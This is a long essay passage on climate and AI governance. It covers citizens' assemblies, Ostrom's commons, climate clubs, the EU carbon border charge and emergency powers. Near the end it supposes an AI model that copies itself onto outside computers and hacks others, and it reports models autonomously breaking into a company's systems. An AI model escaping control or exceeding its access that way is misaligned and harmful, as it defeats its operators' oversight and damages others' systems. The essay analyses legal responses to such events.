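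This certainly showed independence, but it reflects poorly on deliberation, because a handful of loud people removed a policy that about half the members had supported. Porter argues that leaders emerge even in assemblies without politicians. His example is a surgeon in the French convention, liked and respected by the other members, who shouted at an expert to stop treating them like children.

Landemore's remedy is to let members run the assembly themselves. She told Chwalisz about a new assembly on property taxes in Connecticut, where the organisers planned to give up their votes on a fixed date in July and let the members choose the experts and the timetable. This would deal with overbearing organisers, but it might worsen the problem of overbearing members.

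### Whether assemblies are fast enough

An assembly can work quickly once it exists. In France's later assembly on end-of-life care, 184 citizens met for 27 days over four months and agreed on 67 recommendations in 2023, according to DemocracyNext's *End of Life Citizens’ Assembly Concludes with 92% Consensus*. The lower house of parliament did not pass a bill on assisted dying until May 2025, and only at first reading.

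The climate convention took 27 months from Macron's announcement to the law, and its own sessions took up less than nine of those months. For climate policy, that delay is harmful but bearable, as long as governments keep cutting emissions in the meantime. AI changes too fast for that timetable, but an assembly could still decide lasting questions, such as which decisions people should never hand over to AI. It could hardly approve each new model unless it sat permanently and had its own technical staff.

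### The right to decide for everyone else

During the end-of-life assembly, a member asked why it had less power than the climate convention. Landemore recalls that the president of the National Assembly replied that citizens chosen by lot "have no legitimacy to decide". Voters did not choose them and cannot remove them. Some democratic theorists similarly object that assemblies bypass the public.

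Landemore's answer is that everyone has an equal chance of selection, but that chance is tiny. In a country of 50 million adults, one assembly of 150 people a year would give each adult about a 1 in 5,500 chance of serving over 60 years. A hundred assemblies a year would raise it to about 1 in 56. A single vote rarely changes anything either, but voters together can remove a government, whereas an assembly has usually disbanded before anyone feels the effects of its decisions.

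Juries are a better precedent. Jurors make binding decisions about other people's lives without being elected, and most people accept this because the question is narrow, the law sets limits and a higher court can hear an appeal. An assembly that decided how to meet a target parliament had already set would be in a similar position. An assembly that could set its own target, raise taxes to pay for it and ignore the courts would be a form of centralised control, even if its members were perfectly representative and served for only a year.

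A referendum is another way to combine an assembly's work with everyone's consent. The French members could have asked for one on most of their measures, but 60 to 80% of the members voted against doing so. Some argued that the public would be less "enlightened" than they were, or would vote for or against Macron rather than on the measures. Landemore thinks they misjudged the public, because polls found majority support for 13 of the 14 main proposals.

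She may be right, although polls taken before a campaign can be misleading. An assembly's backing might not protect a measure much. Pfeffer describes survey experiments in the United States and Germany in which support for a carbon tax costing households about $50 a month rose when people read that a citizens' assembly had endorsed it. Support rose about as much when the endorsement came from the government or an environmental group, and more when it came from scientists.

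## The argument for many centres of decision

A ruler, a parliament and a citizens' assembly can each make one decision for everybody. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found that people often manage without a single authority deciding for them all.

Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons", which described the ruin of a shared pasture, had persuaded many economists and officials that a shared resource needs either a government to control it or private owners to divide it up. Ostrom spent decades collecting cases in which users managed a shared resource without either.

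### A pasture that survived

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described the Swiss village of Törbel, which the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Families there own their hayfields and gardens but share the high summer meadows. Under a rule from 1517, no family may send more cows up the mountain than it can feed through the winter. Neighbours can easily check this because they can see each other's cows and hay. A village official fines anyone who breaks the rule and keeps half the money. Outsiders who buy land in the village do not get grazing rights. The meadows have stayed productive for about five centuries.

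Törbel does use coercion, as Hobbes would have expected. But the villagers write the rules themselves and elect the officials who enforce them.

Ostrom compared long-lived arrangements in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines with others that had failed. Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, the printed version of her Nobel lecture, returned to the conditions that the lasting ones tended to share:

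1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to what they take.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch both the users and the resource, and they answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
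6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small organisations sit inside bigger ones that handle what the small ones cannot.

These are patterns in case studies, so they don't guarantee success. But they refute the claim that people who share a resource will always ruin it unless someone rules them or buys them out.

### From villages to the planet

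Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, applied research on polycentric governance to the climate. In polycentric governance, many overlapping bodies decide independently and adjust to one another. She and her colleagues first studied it in American cities, where critics thought that dozens of separate local governments must mean chaos. When they compared police forces, they never found a large department that served its neighbourhoods better than smaller departments served similar neighbourhoods nearby.

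She thought climate experts, like the critics of city government, wrongly assumed that only the largest scale counts. Insulation lowers a family's bills, and less traffic gives a city cleaner air, so many measures benefit the people who take them even if nobody abroad acts. Small groups also find it easier to build trust, and many separate experiments produce more knowledge than one. She warned that waiting for a global treaty before doing anything was the riskiest course.

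Some of her examples are minor. Students at Oberlin College in Ohio cut their electricity use by 32% when dormitories competed and could see their own consumption, but the competition lasted only two weeks.

Moving from a village to the planet raises bigger problems. No country can keep another's CO2 out of the air the way Törbel can keep a stranger's cows off the meadow. A villager who overgrazes will see the damage within a few summers, while most of the harm from a tonne of CO2 falls on people far away or not yet born. Törbel also has a canton and a country above it, with courts that recognise its rules, but nothing similar exists above countries. Climate meets the monitoring condition best, since outsiders can estimate any country's fossil emissions fairly well.

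Ostrom knew that her evidence came from small and medium-sized groups, and called a treaty "vital". She also discussed how scattered efforts go wrong. Production can move to places with weaker rules, which economists call *leakage*. Policies that differ from place to place make it harder to sell new technology, and unqualified consultants certify emissions cuts that may not be real. Some participants free-ride or cheat. Under a United Nations (UN) scheme that paid for emissions cuts in developing countries, makers of refrigerant gases could earn almost twice as much by destroying a by-product called HFC-23 as by selling the refrigerant. Some appear to have produced HFC-23 mainly to be paid for destroying it.

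### How the ten countries' choice can change

In the example with ten countries, acting costs a country 3 and benefits it by 1, so it loses 2 by acting, whatever the others do. Three things could change that without a world sovereign.

Countries that act could use tariffs to penalise those that don't. Suppose acting costs a country a net 2, and each country that acts charges each one that doesn't 0.5. If two countries act, an outsider pays only 1 in tariffs, so it stays out. Either of the two would also gain by quitting, since it would save 2 and pay only 0.5. If five countries act, an outsider pays 2.5, so it joins, and the next one has even more reason to. The penalty works only if about half the countries start together.

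Technology could also get cheaper. If the cost of acting falls from 3 to 1.5, a country loses only 0.5 by joining, and a club of two countries is big enough to draw in a third. If the cost falls below 1, every country gains by acting alone.

Local benefits also reduce a country's loss. If closing coal plants gives its citizens cleaner air worth 1, the loss falls from 2 to 1. If the cost also falls to 1.5, the country gains 0.5 even if the other nine do nothing.

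Technology has probably done the most so far. UNEP's latest assessment, which Desdemona Despair reproduces, finds that solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts. Texas has no climate law like California's, yet it generates more wind power than any other American state. But cheap solar panels don't make it profitable to shut a coal plant with 20 years left to run, and they do little to cut emissions from cement or long flights.

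### Nordhaus's climate club

The American economist William Nordhaus worked out the penalty in detail in *Climate Clubs* (2015), which starts from a calculation much like the one above. If ten equal countries each set a carbon price to suit themselves, each counts only its own tenth of the damage, so the price is a tenth of what would be best for the world. Voluntary agreements barely help. In his simplest model, the ten countries form five pairs and the price rises to a fifth of the best level. Larger groups break up because each member does better by leaving.

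Members of his club must keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed level, such as $25 per ton of CO2, by whatever method they like. They must also put a uniform tariff of a few percent on *all* imports from countries outside the club.

Nordhaus illustrates this with the United States deciding whether to join the club when every other rich country already has. With no tariff, it gains $7 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. Most of the change comes from tariffs that the United States would impose on the remaining outsiders. This source of gain disappears as the club grows, but by then an outsider faces tariffs almost everywhere.

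He then ran the model for 15 countries and regions. None of them joined without a tariff. At $25 per ton, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even when the tariff was 10%, because cutting emissions cost them more than the tariff did.

The club works best for targets that are too modest, which is a serious limitation. With everyone taking part, a carbon price of $25 would cut emissions by 18%, $50 by 36% and $100 by 72%. UNEP's path back to 1.5°C needs a cut of 69% between 2025 and 2040, although this is measured from a different baseline. Technology has become cheaper since 2015, so the same carbon price should now cut emissions by more.

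The model also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate and that governments rewrite trade law to allow the tariffs. The trade wars since 2018 make the first assumption look optimistic. The burden would also be uneven. South Africa, which burns a lot of coal, joined in only 45% of the cases with a tariff, compared with 83% for the European Union, and it often lost out whether or not it joined.

### The EU's carbon border charge

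The European Union (EU) has built something that resembles a club but has the narrower purpose of addressing the leakage that worried Ostrom. Factories in the EU must hold an allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit. The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism puts a matching charge on imports, so a steelmaker gains nothing by moving to a country with no carbon price.

The charge applies to steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). CMS's *EU CBAM* explains that the paying phase began on 1 January 2026 and that since April only authorised importers may bring these goods in. From February 2027, they will buy certificates for their 2026 imports. The price follows the EU's allowance auctions, and *CBAM Certificates*, from Ireland's EPA, gives it as €75.28 per tonne of CO2 for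 the second quarter of 2026.

At that price, an importer would owe about €150 on a tonne of steel whose production emitted two tonnes of CO2. Importers pay much less at first, because EU steelmakers still receive most of their allowances free and importers get a matching discount. The 2023 law phases out both by 2034. It also lets importers deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. If the steel came from a country that charged €30 per tonne of CO2, the full bill would fall to about €90, and the other €60 would go to that country's treasury instead of Europe's. That gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon.

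A border charge on carbon probably doesn't give other countries a very strong reason to join. Nordhaus concluded that such charges have little effect on whether countries join, because they cover only the carbon in traded goods. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a border charge would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. A steel company could also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

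On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to extend the charge to 417 more products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, starting in 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that this would raise the annual value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion, though both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally. The EU imports roughly €2.4 trillion of goods a year, so the charge would still apply to only about 11% of them, whereas Nordhaus's tariff would apply to everything an outsider sold.

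Developing countries object that the EU imposed the charge without their agreement. They have a point, which Pettit's idea of non-domination captures well. Even when power is dispersed among many centres, the centres may be unequal, so a European law can threaten the job of an Indian steelworker who can't vote in European elections.

### Why the Montreal Protocol did better than Paris

Trade measures have a good record in one environmental treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The treaty set binding dates for phasing out the controlled chemicals and banned members from trading in them with countries that had not joined. Poorer countries got extra time and, from the early 1990s, money from a fund that richer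 countries paid into.

Every member of the UN eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, and a 2022 scientific assessment for UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

The trade ban deserves only part of the credit. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that American benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancers, would far exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone. In terms of the ten-country example, the biggest player was already better off acting, so the penalty was needed only to bring in the others.

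The treaty also survived a serious case of cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Using measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Beijing either hadn't known what factories in its provinces were doing or hadn't stopped them, and foreign scientists forced it to act with evidence from air samples.

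Frontier AI, like CFCs, has few producers. But no company has a safer product ready to replace frontier models, and nobody can detect a dangerous model by sampling the air, as scientists can with CFC emissions.

Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, each government chooses its own target and must submit a new one every five years. It must report on its progress but faces no penalty for setting a weak target or missing a strong one. The United States has left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, and nobody imposed sanctions either time.

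The Paris Agreement has probably had some effect. When governments adopted it, projections of warming by 2100 under existing policies were around 3 to 3.5°C, and UNEP now projects 2.8°C. Nobody can say how much of the improvement comes from the agreement and how much from cheap solar power, although government subsidies helped make solar power cheap.

By UNEP's count, about two thirds of countries submitted new climate targets in the latest round. If governments meet them in full, emissions will fall 5 to 8% by 2030, but UNEP's path back to 1.5°C requires a cut of 18%. Climate Action Tracker considers the round closed and finds that it did not meaningfully improve the outlook.

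COP31, the annual UN climate conference, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, two days late and without an overall agreement. Countries did agree on 36 other items, including finance and adaptation (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). The proposed pact failed over fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and a European delegate would no doubt blame the governments that refused to mention it. Either side could block the pact because it required consensus.

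### What American states and cities could do alone

Ostrom relied heavily on examples from American states and cities, so the federal government's retreats from climate policy under Donald Trump, from 2017 to 2021 and since 2025, have been a fair test of her argument.

The states have had some success. California passed a law in 2006 to return its emissions to their 1990 level by 2020, and reached that level in 2016. In 2025 it extended its carbon market to 2045. When Trump first announced that the US would leave the Paris Agreement, in June 2017, only Hawaii had a law requiring all its electricity to come from renewable sources. By 2023 more than a dozen states had set a similar goal for renewable or carbon-free power. The US Climate Alliance, a group of about two dozen governors that formed in response to the announcement, calculates that its members' net emissions in 2023 were about a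 quarter below their 2005 level. For the whole country, the fall was around 17 or 18%.

The comparison makes the states' policies look more effective than they were, because the states that joined tend to have less heavy industry and were already more inclined to act. Cheap gas and federal subsidies also helped them. Better evidence comes from the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, in which north-eastern states cap emissions from power stations and auction the permits. The economists Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff (2015) estimated that the region's emissions would have been 24% higher without the scheme. Later research found leakage here too, as some generation had moved to neighbouring states outside the scheme. States can also leave, as Pennsylvania did in November 2025.

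Cities have a weaker record. By 2010, 1,026 American mayors had pledged to cut emissions. Ten years later, researchers writing for the Brookings Institution found that only 45 of the 100 largest cities had both a target and an emissions inventory to measure it against. About two thirds of those were behind schedule. New York has since done well with a charge on driving into Manhattan, much like the London one that Ostrom praised. About 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone in 2025, the charge's first year. A federal judge stopped Washington from punishing the state for the charge, and it survived politically in part because New Yorkers themselves get the quieter streets and the money for the subway.

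The federal government could still do a lot of damage. In June 2025, Congress and Trump revoked the federal permission for California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, which eleven other states had copied. A month later, Congress cut short the tax credits for wind and solar power, and no state could afford to replace them. Federal officials also ordered developers to stop building offshore wind farms that north-eastern states were counting on, though courts let some of the work resume. States cannot sign treaties or impose tariffs, so they cannot form a club of their own. They continued climate policy while the federal government was hostile to it, but only on matters that it had left to them.

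### Gardiner's global convention

Ostrom and Nordhaus both assume that each country at least looks after itself. In *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, Gardiner (2022) thinks this assumption hides the worst part of the problem, because today's governments do not reliably look after their own countries' futures.

Suppose that nine tenths of the benefit from closing coal plants in the ten countries arrives after today's leaders have died, and that the leaders ignore that part. Each country then counts a benefit of 0.1 from each participant instead of 1. If all ten act, each pays 3 and its leaders count a total benefit of only 1. All ten governments would agree to do nothing, and none of them would be free-riding. A tariff couldn't fix this, because no government would want to start the club.

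Gardiner's answer is the global convention he has advocated since *A Call for a Global Constitutional Convention Focused on Future Generations* (2014). He compares it to the 1787 convention that designed the United States government. His convention would consider threats of every kind, not just climate change, and aim for permanent bodies with lasting authority. People born in different periods, over centuries and probably millennia, would have separate representatives.

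He thinks smaller proposals, such as a world climate bank or a parliamentary ombudsman for the future, are too piecemeal. Each might achieve its aim and still leave people in 2200 exposed to harm from whatever their predecessors find profitable next. He also expects that anyone who tried to make these smaller bodies adequate would reinvent the global ones.

The philosopher Anja Karnein, who also favours reform, would limit the new institutions to threats above a high threshold of harm. Gardiner replies that this would permit "squandering generations", who could waste most of what they inherited as long as they stopped short of catastrophe. This reply overlooks an advantage of Karnein's limit. Without it, a permanent body with a mandate to stop waste could object to almost any budget, and the people it spoke for could never correct it or vote it out. Gardiner wants the new institutions to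 respect the proper domains of existing ones, but someone would have to decide where those domains end. The precedent of 1787 is not entirely reassuring, since the delegates went to Philadelphia to revise the Articles of Confederation and replaced them instead.

Gardiner is right that dispersed action has been too weak. The national targets for 2030 add up to less than half of the cut that UNEP's path requires, and no one is responsible for the shortfall. But his remedy, a global constitutional convention, is slower still. In *Motivating (or Baby-Stepping Toward) a Global Constitutional Convention for Future Generation* (2019), he answers that rival proposals must face the same complaints about naivety and urgency. That was a reasonable reply in 2019, but since then the 27 EU countries have proposed, passed and started to apply a carbon border charge within five years. No government has called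 the convention, and the Declaration on Future Generations that the UN adopted in 2024 is not binding. At the climate talks in Antalya, governments also failed to agree on an agenda item about how the talks should make decisions.

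## Are climate change and AI emergencies in the legal sense?

Treaties and new institutions take years, but most governments can act within hours if they declare an emergency. About nine in ten national constitutions provide for this, and 99 governments declared one in spring 2020 because of COVID-19. A declaration usually shifts power from the legislature and courts to the executive, and lets the executive temporarily restrict some rights. Some legal scholars want governments to use these powers to cut emissions, and American politicians have begun to propose similar powers for AI.

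### Sudden and temporary

Lazar and Wallace distinguish an emergency from a crisis. Anyone can call something a crisis, but an emergency exists in law only when the proper authority declares one, and the declaration changes what the government may do. They compare a crisis to a declaration of love and an emergency to a marriage contract.

Like Mittiga, they accept emergency powers only where these are necessary and likely to work. For them, this means the threat must be urgent and dangerous. It must also be sudden and temporary, so that normal legislation is impossible or inappropriate. A dam that may burst tonight meets all four conditions. They say climate change meets only the first two, so there is time to make laws.

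Mittiga calls suddenness and brevity ad hoc conditions that seem meant mainly to exclude climate change. He imagines scientists discovering an asteroid that will very probably hit the Earth by the end of the century. Governments can prevent most of the harm, but only if they start sweeping joint action immediately and keep it up for decades. He thinks this would be an emergency that could justify special legal powers, even though it is not sudden and the response would not be temporary.

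The asteroid example shows that a distant threat can require action today, but for Lazar and Wallace, suddenness matters because it leaves a legislature no time to act. If the impact is 60 years away, a parliament can spend a month on a law that raises taxes, takes over rocket factories and sets up a space programme. A month's delay would do little harm, and nobody would need to rule by decree.

Now suppose the only chance of deflecting the asteroid is a launch within ten days. The impact is just as far away, but there may be no time to pass a bill, and a president would have a good case for seizing a rocket. So the test should be how long people have to decide, which may have little to do with when the harm arrives. Mittiga is right that suddenness is a poor measure of that time.

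His example still doesn't make climate change a legal emergency, because there is no launch date. At UNEP's rate of about 0.1°C for every five years of emissions, waiting six months for a law would add about 0.01°C, even if the whole world waited. There may be thresholds that nobody can locate in advance, which is a reason to legislate quickly, as legislatures sometimes do. In 2008 the US Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's proposal, although the House voted down the first version.

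The asteroid example also doesn't settle what should happen if parliament has plenty of time and votes no. It can be hard to tell whether a legislature is unable to act or unwilling to. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can block most bills, so a climate law may fail even though most senators want it. But a simple majority could change that rule and has chosen to keep it, so the Senate is not unable to act in the way a parliament is when an invasion stops it from meeting. For that situation, Germany's constitution provides a small joint committee to act in parliament's place.

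Brevity also matters because special powers that last for decades become the normal way of governing the country, whatever the law calls them.

### Who declares an emergency, and who can end it

Lazar and Wallace say that in a constitutional democracy all branches of government manage emergency powers. The executive acts first, then the legislature ratifies its measures and the courts review them. How well this works depends on details that vary widely.

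In Britain, ministers can make emergency regulations, but these lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers can then make new ones, which Parliament must also approve. Germany's constitution protects the constitutional court during an emergency and allows only narrow limits on basic rights. In France, the president can take whatever measures a grave threat requires, and decides both whether the threat is grave enough and when it is over. Charles de Gaulle used this power in 1961 against an attempted military coup in Algeria, and kept it for months after the coup failed.

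American law makes emergencies easy to declare and hard to end. Kranz (2026) explains in *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court* that under the National Emergencies Act the president need only issue a proclamation and name the powers he intends to use. The Act doesn't define an emergency, require any findings or provide for judicial review. A declaration can unlock about 150 powers in other laws, though many of those laws set conditions of their own. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

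Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so a president with 34 loyal senators can keep an emergency going. Donald Trump declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Congress voted twice to end it, and he vetoed both times.

### Schmitt, Rossiter and Ackerman

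Carl Schmitt would have considered these rules inadequate. He argued that no law can describe every possible emergency in advance, so somebody has to judge whether one exists, and whoever has the final word is above the rules. Mittiga remarks that Lazar and Wallace nearly reverse this view by defining an emergency as whatever the proper authority decides is one.

Schmitt was right that the law cannot remove the need for judgement. But if a president can declare an emergency and a parliament or court can end it, none of them has the kind of power Schmitt thought somebody must have.

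The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter accepted much of Schmitt's diagnosis but wanted to save democracy. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he argued that democratic government is built for normal times, and that a democracy in mortal danger must concentrate power for a while or perish. He was willing to accept "the temporary sacrifice of democracy itself". One of his conditions was that the people who decide that emergency powers are needed should not be the ones who will hold them. Mittiga notes that Rossiter also thought large crises always leave lasting changes in government, most of them for the worse.

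Rossiter's model was the Roman Republic, whose Senate could ask the consuls, the two chief executives, to appoint a dictator. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, explains why this worked so well. A consul couldn't appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist appointing anyone unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months. Mittiga says the Senate could renew the term, but Ackerman says nobody could. About 90 men held the office over three centuries, and none stayed past his term. Sulla and Julius Caesar later revived the title without the time limit, and the Republic fell soon afterwards.

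Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, thinks that modern countries can't copy this, because they would have to replace their most experienced leader just as the trouble began. He proposes that the legislature renew an emergency every two months or so, by a larger majority each time. Suppose a president declares an emergency on 1 March, while a legislature of 100 members is in session:

| Period | Votes needed to continue | Votes that can end it |
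|---|---|---|
| 1–7 March | None (the executive acts alone) | – |
| 8 March–7 May | 51 | 50 |
| 8 May–7 July | 60 | 41 |
| 8 July–7 September | 70 | 31 |
| From 8 September, every two months | 80 | 21 |

If the legislature does nothing, the emergency ends. After about six months, 21 members could end it, whereas under current American law it can take 67 senators. Ackerman expects the rising threshold for renewal to restrain the president from the start, because he will soon need his opponents' votes. It also lets cautious legislators support the emergency right after an attack and withdraw their support later without looking weak. Israel shows why requiring only a simple majority may not be enough. Its parliament must renew a state of emergency at least once a year, and the country has been under one since its creation in 1948.

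Ackerman designed the scheme for terrorist attacks, which can kill many people but do not replace the government. He treats invasions and coups separately, because a state fighting for its existence may need powers nobody anticipated. Climate change could eventually be worse than either, but a government that declared a climate emergency would still be in office ten years later and would still have its special powers. Ackerman's rising majorities are meant to prevent this.

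His timetable would make a long climate emergency almost impossible. An emergency that began in March 2027 and lasted until the end of 2050 would need about 140 consecutive votes, each with at least 80% in favour. A legislature with that much support for climate action could pass any ordinary law it liked.

### Weimar and the record since

Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution let the president rule by decree when public order was in danger. President Friedrich Ebert used it in 1923 to help the republic survive hyperinflation and attempted coups, the kind of success Rossiter had in mind. From 1930, decrees increasingly replaced laws because parliament could not agree. The Reichstag, the lower house, passed 98 laws in 1930 and 5 in 1932, while emergency decrees rose from 5 to 66.

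The Reichstag could revoke a decree by majority vote, but when it did so in July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved it and reissued the decree. Lazar and Wallace argue that governing by decree came to seem normal, which helped Hitler. The day after the Reichstag building burned on 27 February 1933, Hindenburg issued a decree suspending basic rights, which the Nazis never restored.

Weimar Germany is the obvious warning for anyone who wants to use emergency powers on the grounds that parliament *will not* act, since Hindenburg's advisers gave much the same reason. Emergency decrees were not the only cause of the republic's fall. By late 1932 the Nazis and Communists, who both wanted to end it, held more than half the seats in parliament.

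Misuse is common elsewhere, though far from universal. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations and classified 115, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break their own constitutions. Unlawful declarations were also more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Among emergencies with domestic causes, they were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency, which is a reason to be wary of adding "climate" to the list.

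Lawful emergency powers may not help much either. In up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, natural disasters that affected similar numbers of people tended to kill more of them where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this difference. The powers may not have caused the deaths, because badly run states may also give themselves stronger powers. Declaring an emergency also made no measurable difference to the death toll. Still, the figures are not evidence that greater powers save more lives.

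Emergencies declared over natural disasters seem to be safer for democracy than those declared over domestic political events. In established democracies between 1973 and 2018, the political emergencies were associated with democratic decline and the disaster emergencies were not. A flood is a natural disaster, but an emergency declared to close coal mines would probably be more like a political one, because the government would be using its powers against people who disagreed with it.

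### The American energy emergency

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump declared a national energy emergency, citing high prices and an "inadequate and intermittent" supply. He told agencies to use emergency powers to speed up energy projects, but the declaration's definition of energy left out wind, solar and electricity storage. Intermittency might explain why wind and solar were excluded, but not batteries, which store power for when the wind drops.

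Kranz, a lawyer at Harvard, writes that the Interior Department then offered faster environmental reviews to fossil fuel, nuclear and some other projects. Reviews that normally take up to a year would take about 14 days, and those with a usual limit of two years would take about 28 days. The department approved the reopening of a uranium mine in Utah after 11 days and gave local tribes one week to comment. It used a 28-day review for the expansion of a Wyoming coal mine that will produce more than 9 million tons of federal coal.

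The Energy Department used a separate legal authority to order power stations to stay open. It didn't need Trump's declaration to do this, though it cited the declaration. Between 2020 and 2024, the department issued eight such orders, all for extreme weather and none for longer than four days. A power company or grid operator had asked for each one. In 2025 the department issued a series of orders, most for about 90 days, that kept coal, oil and gas plants running past their closing dates. Nobody outside the department had formally asked for them. E&E News' *Coal over wind* reports that the department used this authority more often that year than in any earlier administration's four-year term.

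"The goal is to stop the political closure of coal plants," Energy Secretary Chris Wright said, according to Utility Dive. In February 2026, the White House's *Strengthening United States National Defense* also cited the energy emergency in ordering the military to buy power from coal plants.

One of the plants was J.H. Campbell, a coal plant in Michigan. Its owner had spent years arranging to replace it, and state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan. Eight days before the plant was due to close, the department ordered it to stay open. Complying with that first order cost a net $53 million.

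Michigan and others sued the Department of Energy and won. Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026) report in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* that all three judges found that the department had exceeded its authority. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the department can use its emergency power only when a risk of substantial harm calls for immediate action by the department in particular. In December 2026, the court rejected the department's attempt to overturn the ruling, according to Howland (2026) in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*.

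This supports Lazar and Wallace's claim that courts can check emergency powers in a democracy, but the check was slow. The court ruled more than a year after the first 90-day order expired, and by then the department had issued more orders.

The D.C. Circuit also said that the department may step in when states are "unable or unwilling" to respond. So unwillingness to act can sometimes justify intervention, but only because Congress had passed a law that let a federal department overrule the states. It doesn't follow that a president may overrule Congress when Congress is unwilling to act.

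The case is a serious problem for anyone who hopes emergency powers can get around the influence of fossil fuel companies. If these companies have captured Western governments, as Mittiga thinks, they can capture the executive, which holds the emergency powers, as well as the legislature. Lazar and Wallace compare normalising such powers to leaving a loaded gun on the table for anyone with a cause to pick up. Trump didn't need a climate emergency as a precedent for his own, but the same Act would have covered both.

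### More than 2,300 climate emergencies

By September 2024, 2,364 jurisdictions in 40 countries had declared a climate emergency, including 18 national governments and the European Union. Mittiga objects that if an emergency is whatever the proper authorities declare, Lazar and Wallace need to explain why these declarations don't count.

They answer that hardly any of the climate declarations had any legal effect. Many came from bodies with no power to declare a legal emergency, and most gave no one any new powers. Mittiga himself had written in his earlier article that governments had rarely followed them with serious action. Oddly, the American energy emergency had large legal effects despite so little evidence of an emergency, while the climate declarations, which were about a real danger, had almost none.

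The declarations may still have had some political value. Britain's House of Commons approved one in May 2019 without a formal vote, and it gave ministers no new powers. The next month, Parliament used an ordinary climate law from 2008 to make net zero emissions by 2050 a legal target. The declaration may have helped build support for the target, although the government's climate advisers had recommended it the day after the declaration.

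Lazar and Wallace fear that people who constantly hear the word "emergency" will take it less seriously when a fire is coming. They point out that some people already refuse to leave because they see evacuation orders as an abuse of power. The worry is reasonable, but they don't show that climate declarations have made people less willing to evacuate.

### AI incidents and AI progress

Suppose an AI company discovers that one of its models has copied itself onto outside computers and is breaking into others. The threat would be sudden and dangerous, and no legislature could pass a law in time. Emergency powers could end once engineers had removed the copies. The case would meet all of Lazar and Wallace's conditions, as long as the powers had a reasonable chance of working. Models have already broken into another company's systems without anyone intending it. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets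 DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes how OpenAI models autonomously hacked Hugging Face, an AI startup.

The steady rise in AI capability is much more like the distant asteroid. A time horizon that doubles every four months is growing fast, but METR publishes the trend, so legislators can see it coming. Passing a law may well be urgent, but that doesn't make it necessary to govern without one. This could change if AI systems took over most AI research and made two years of progress, at today's pace, in a few weeks, which is a good reason to pass the law beforehand.

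Some cases fall in between. Suppose a company plans to publish a model for download on Friday, and tests on Tuesday show that it could help people make a pathogen. The progress behind the model was gradual, but nobody can recall the copies after Friday, so the release date works like the ten-day launch window. An order delaying the release for a week or two, until a court or legislature could consider it, would be easy to defend. The same tests would not justify an indefinite ban on all new models by decree.

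The case for emergency power is strongest when an AI system escapes its operator's control, but this is also where American law is weakest. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off such a system's electricity quickly. The president could declare a national emergency, but Congress designed the resulting powers for other dangers. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report on the training of their most powerful models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His administration has since used AI to justify burning more coal, citing the growth of AI data centres in the second Campbell order as part of the energy emergency.

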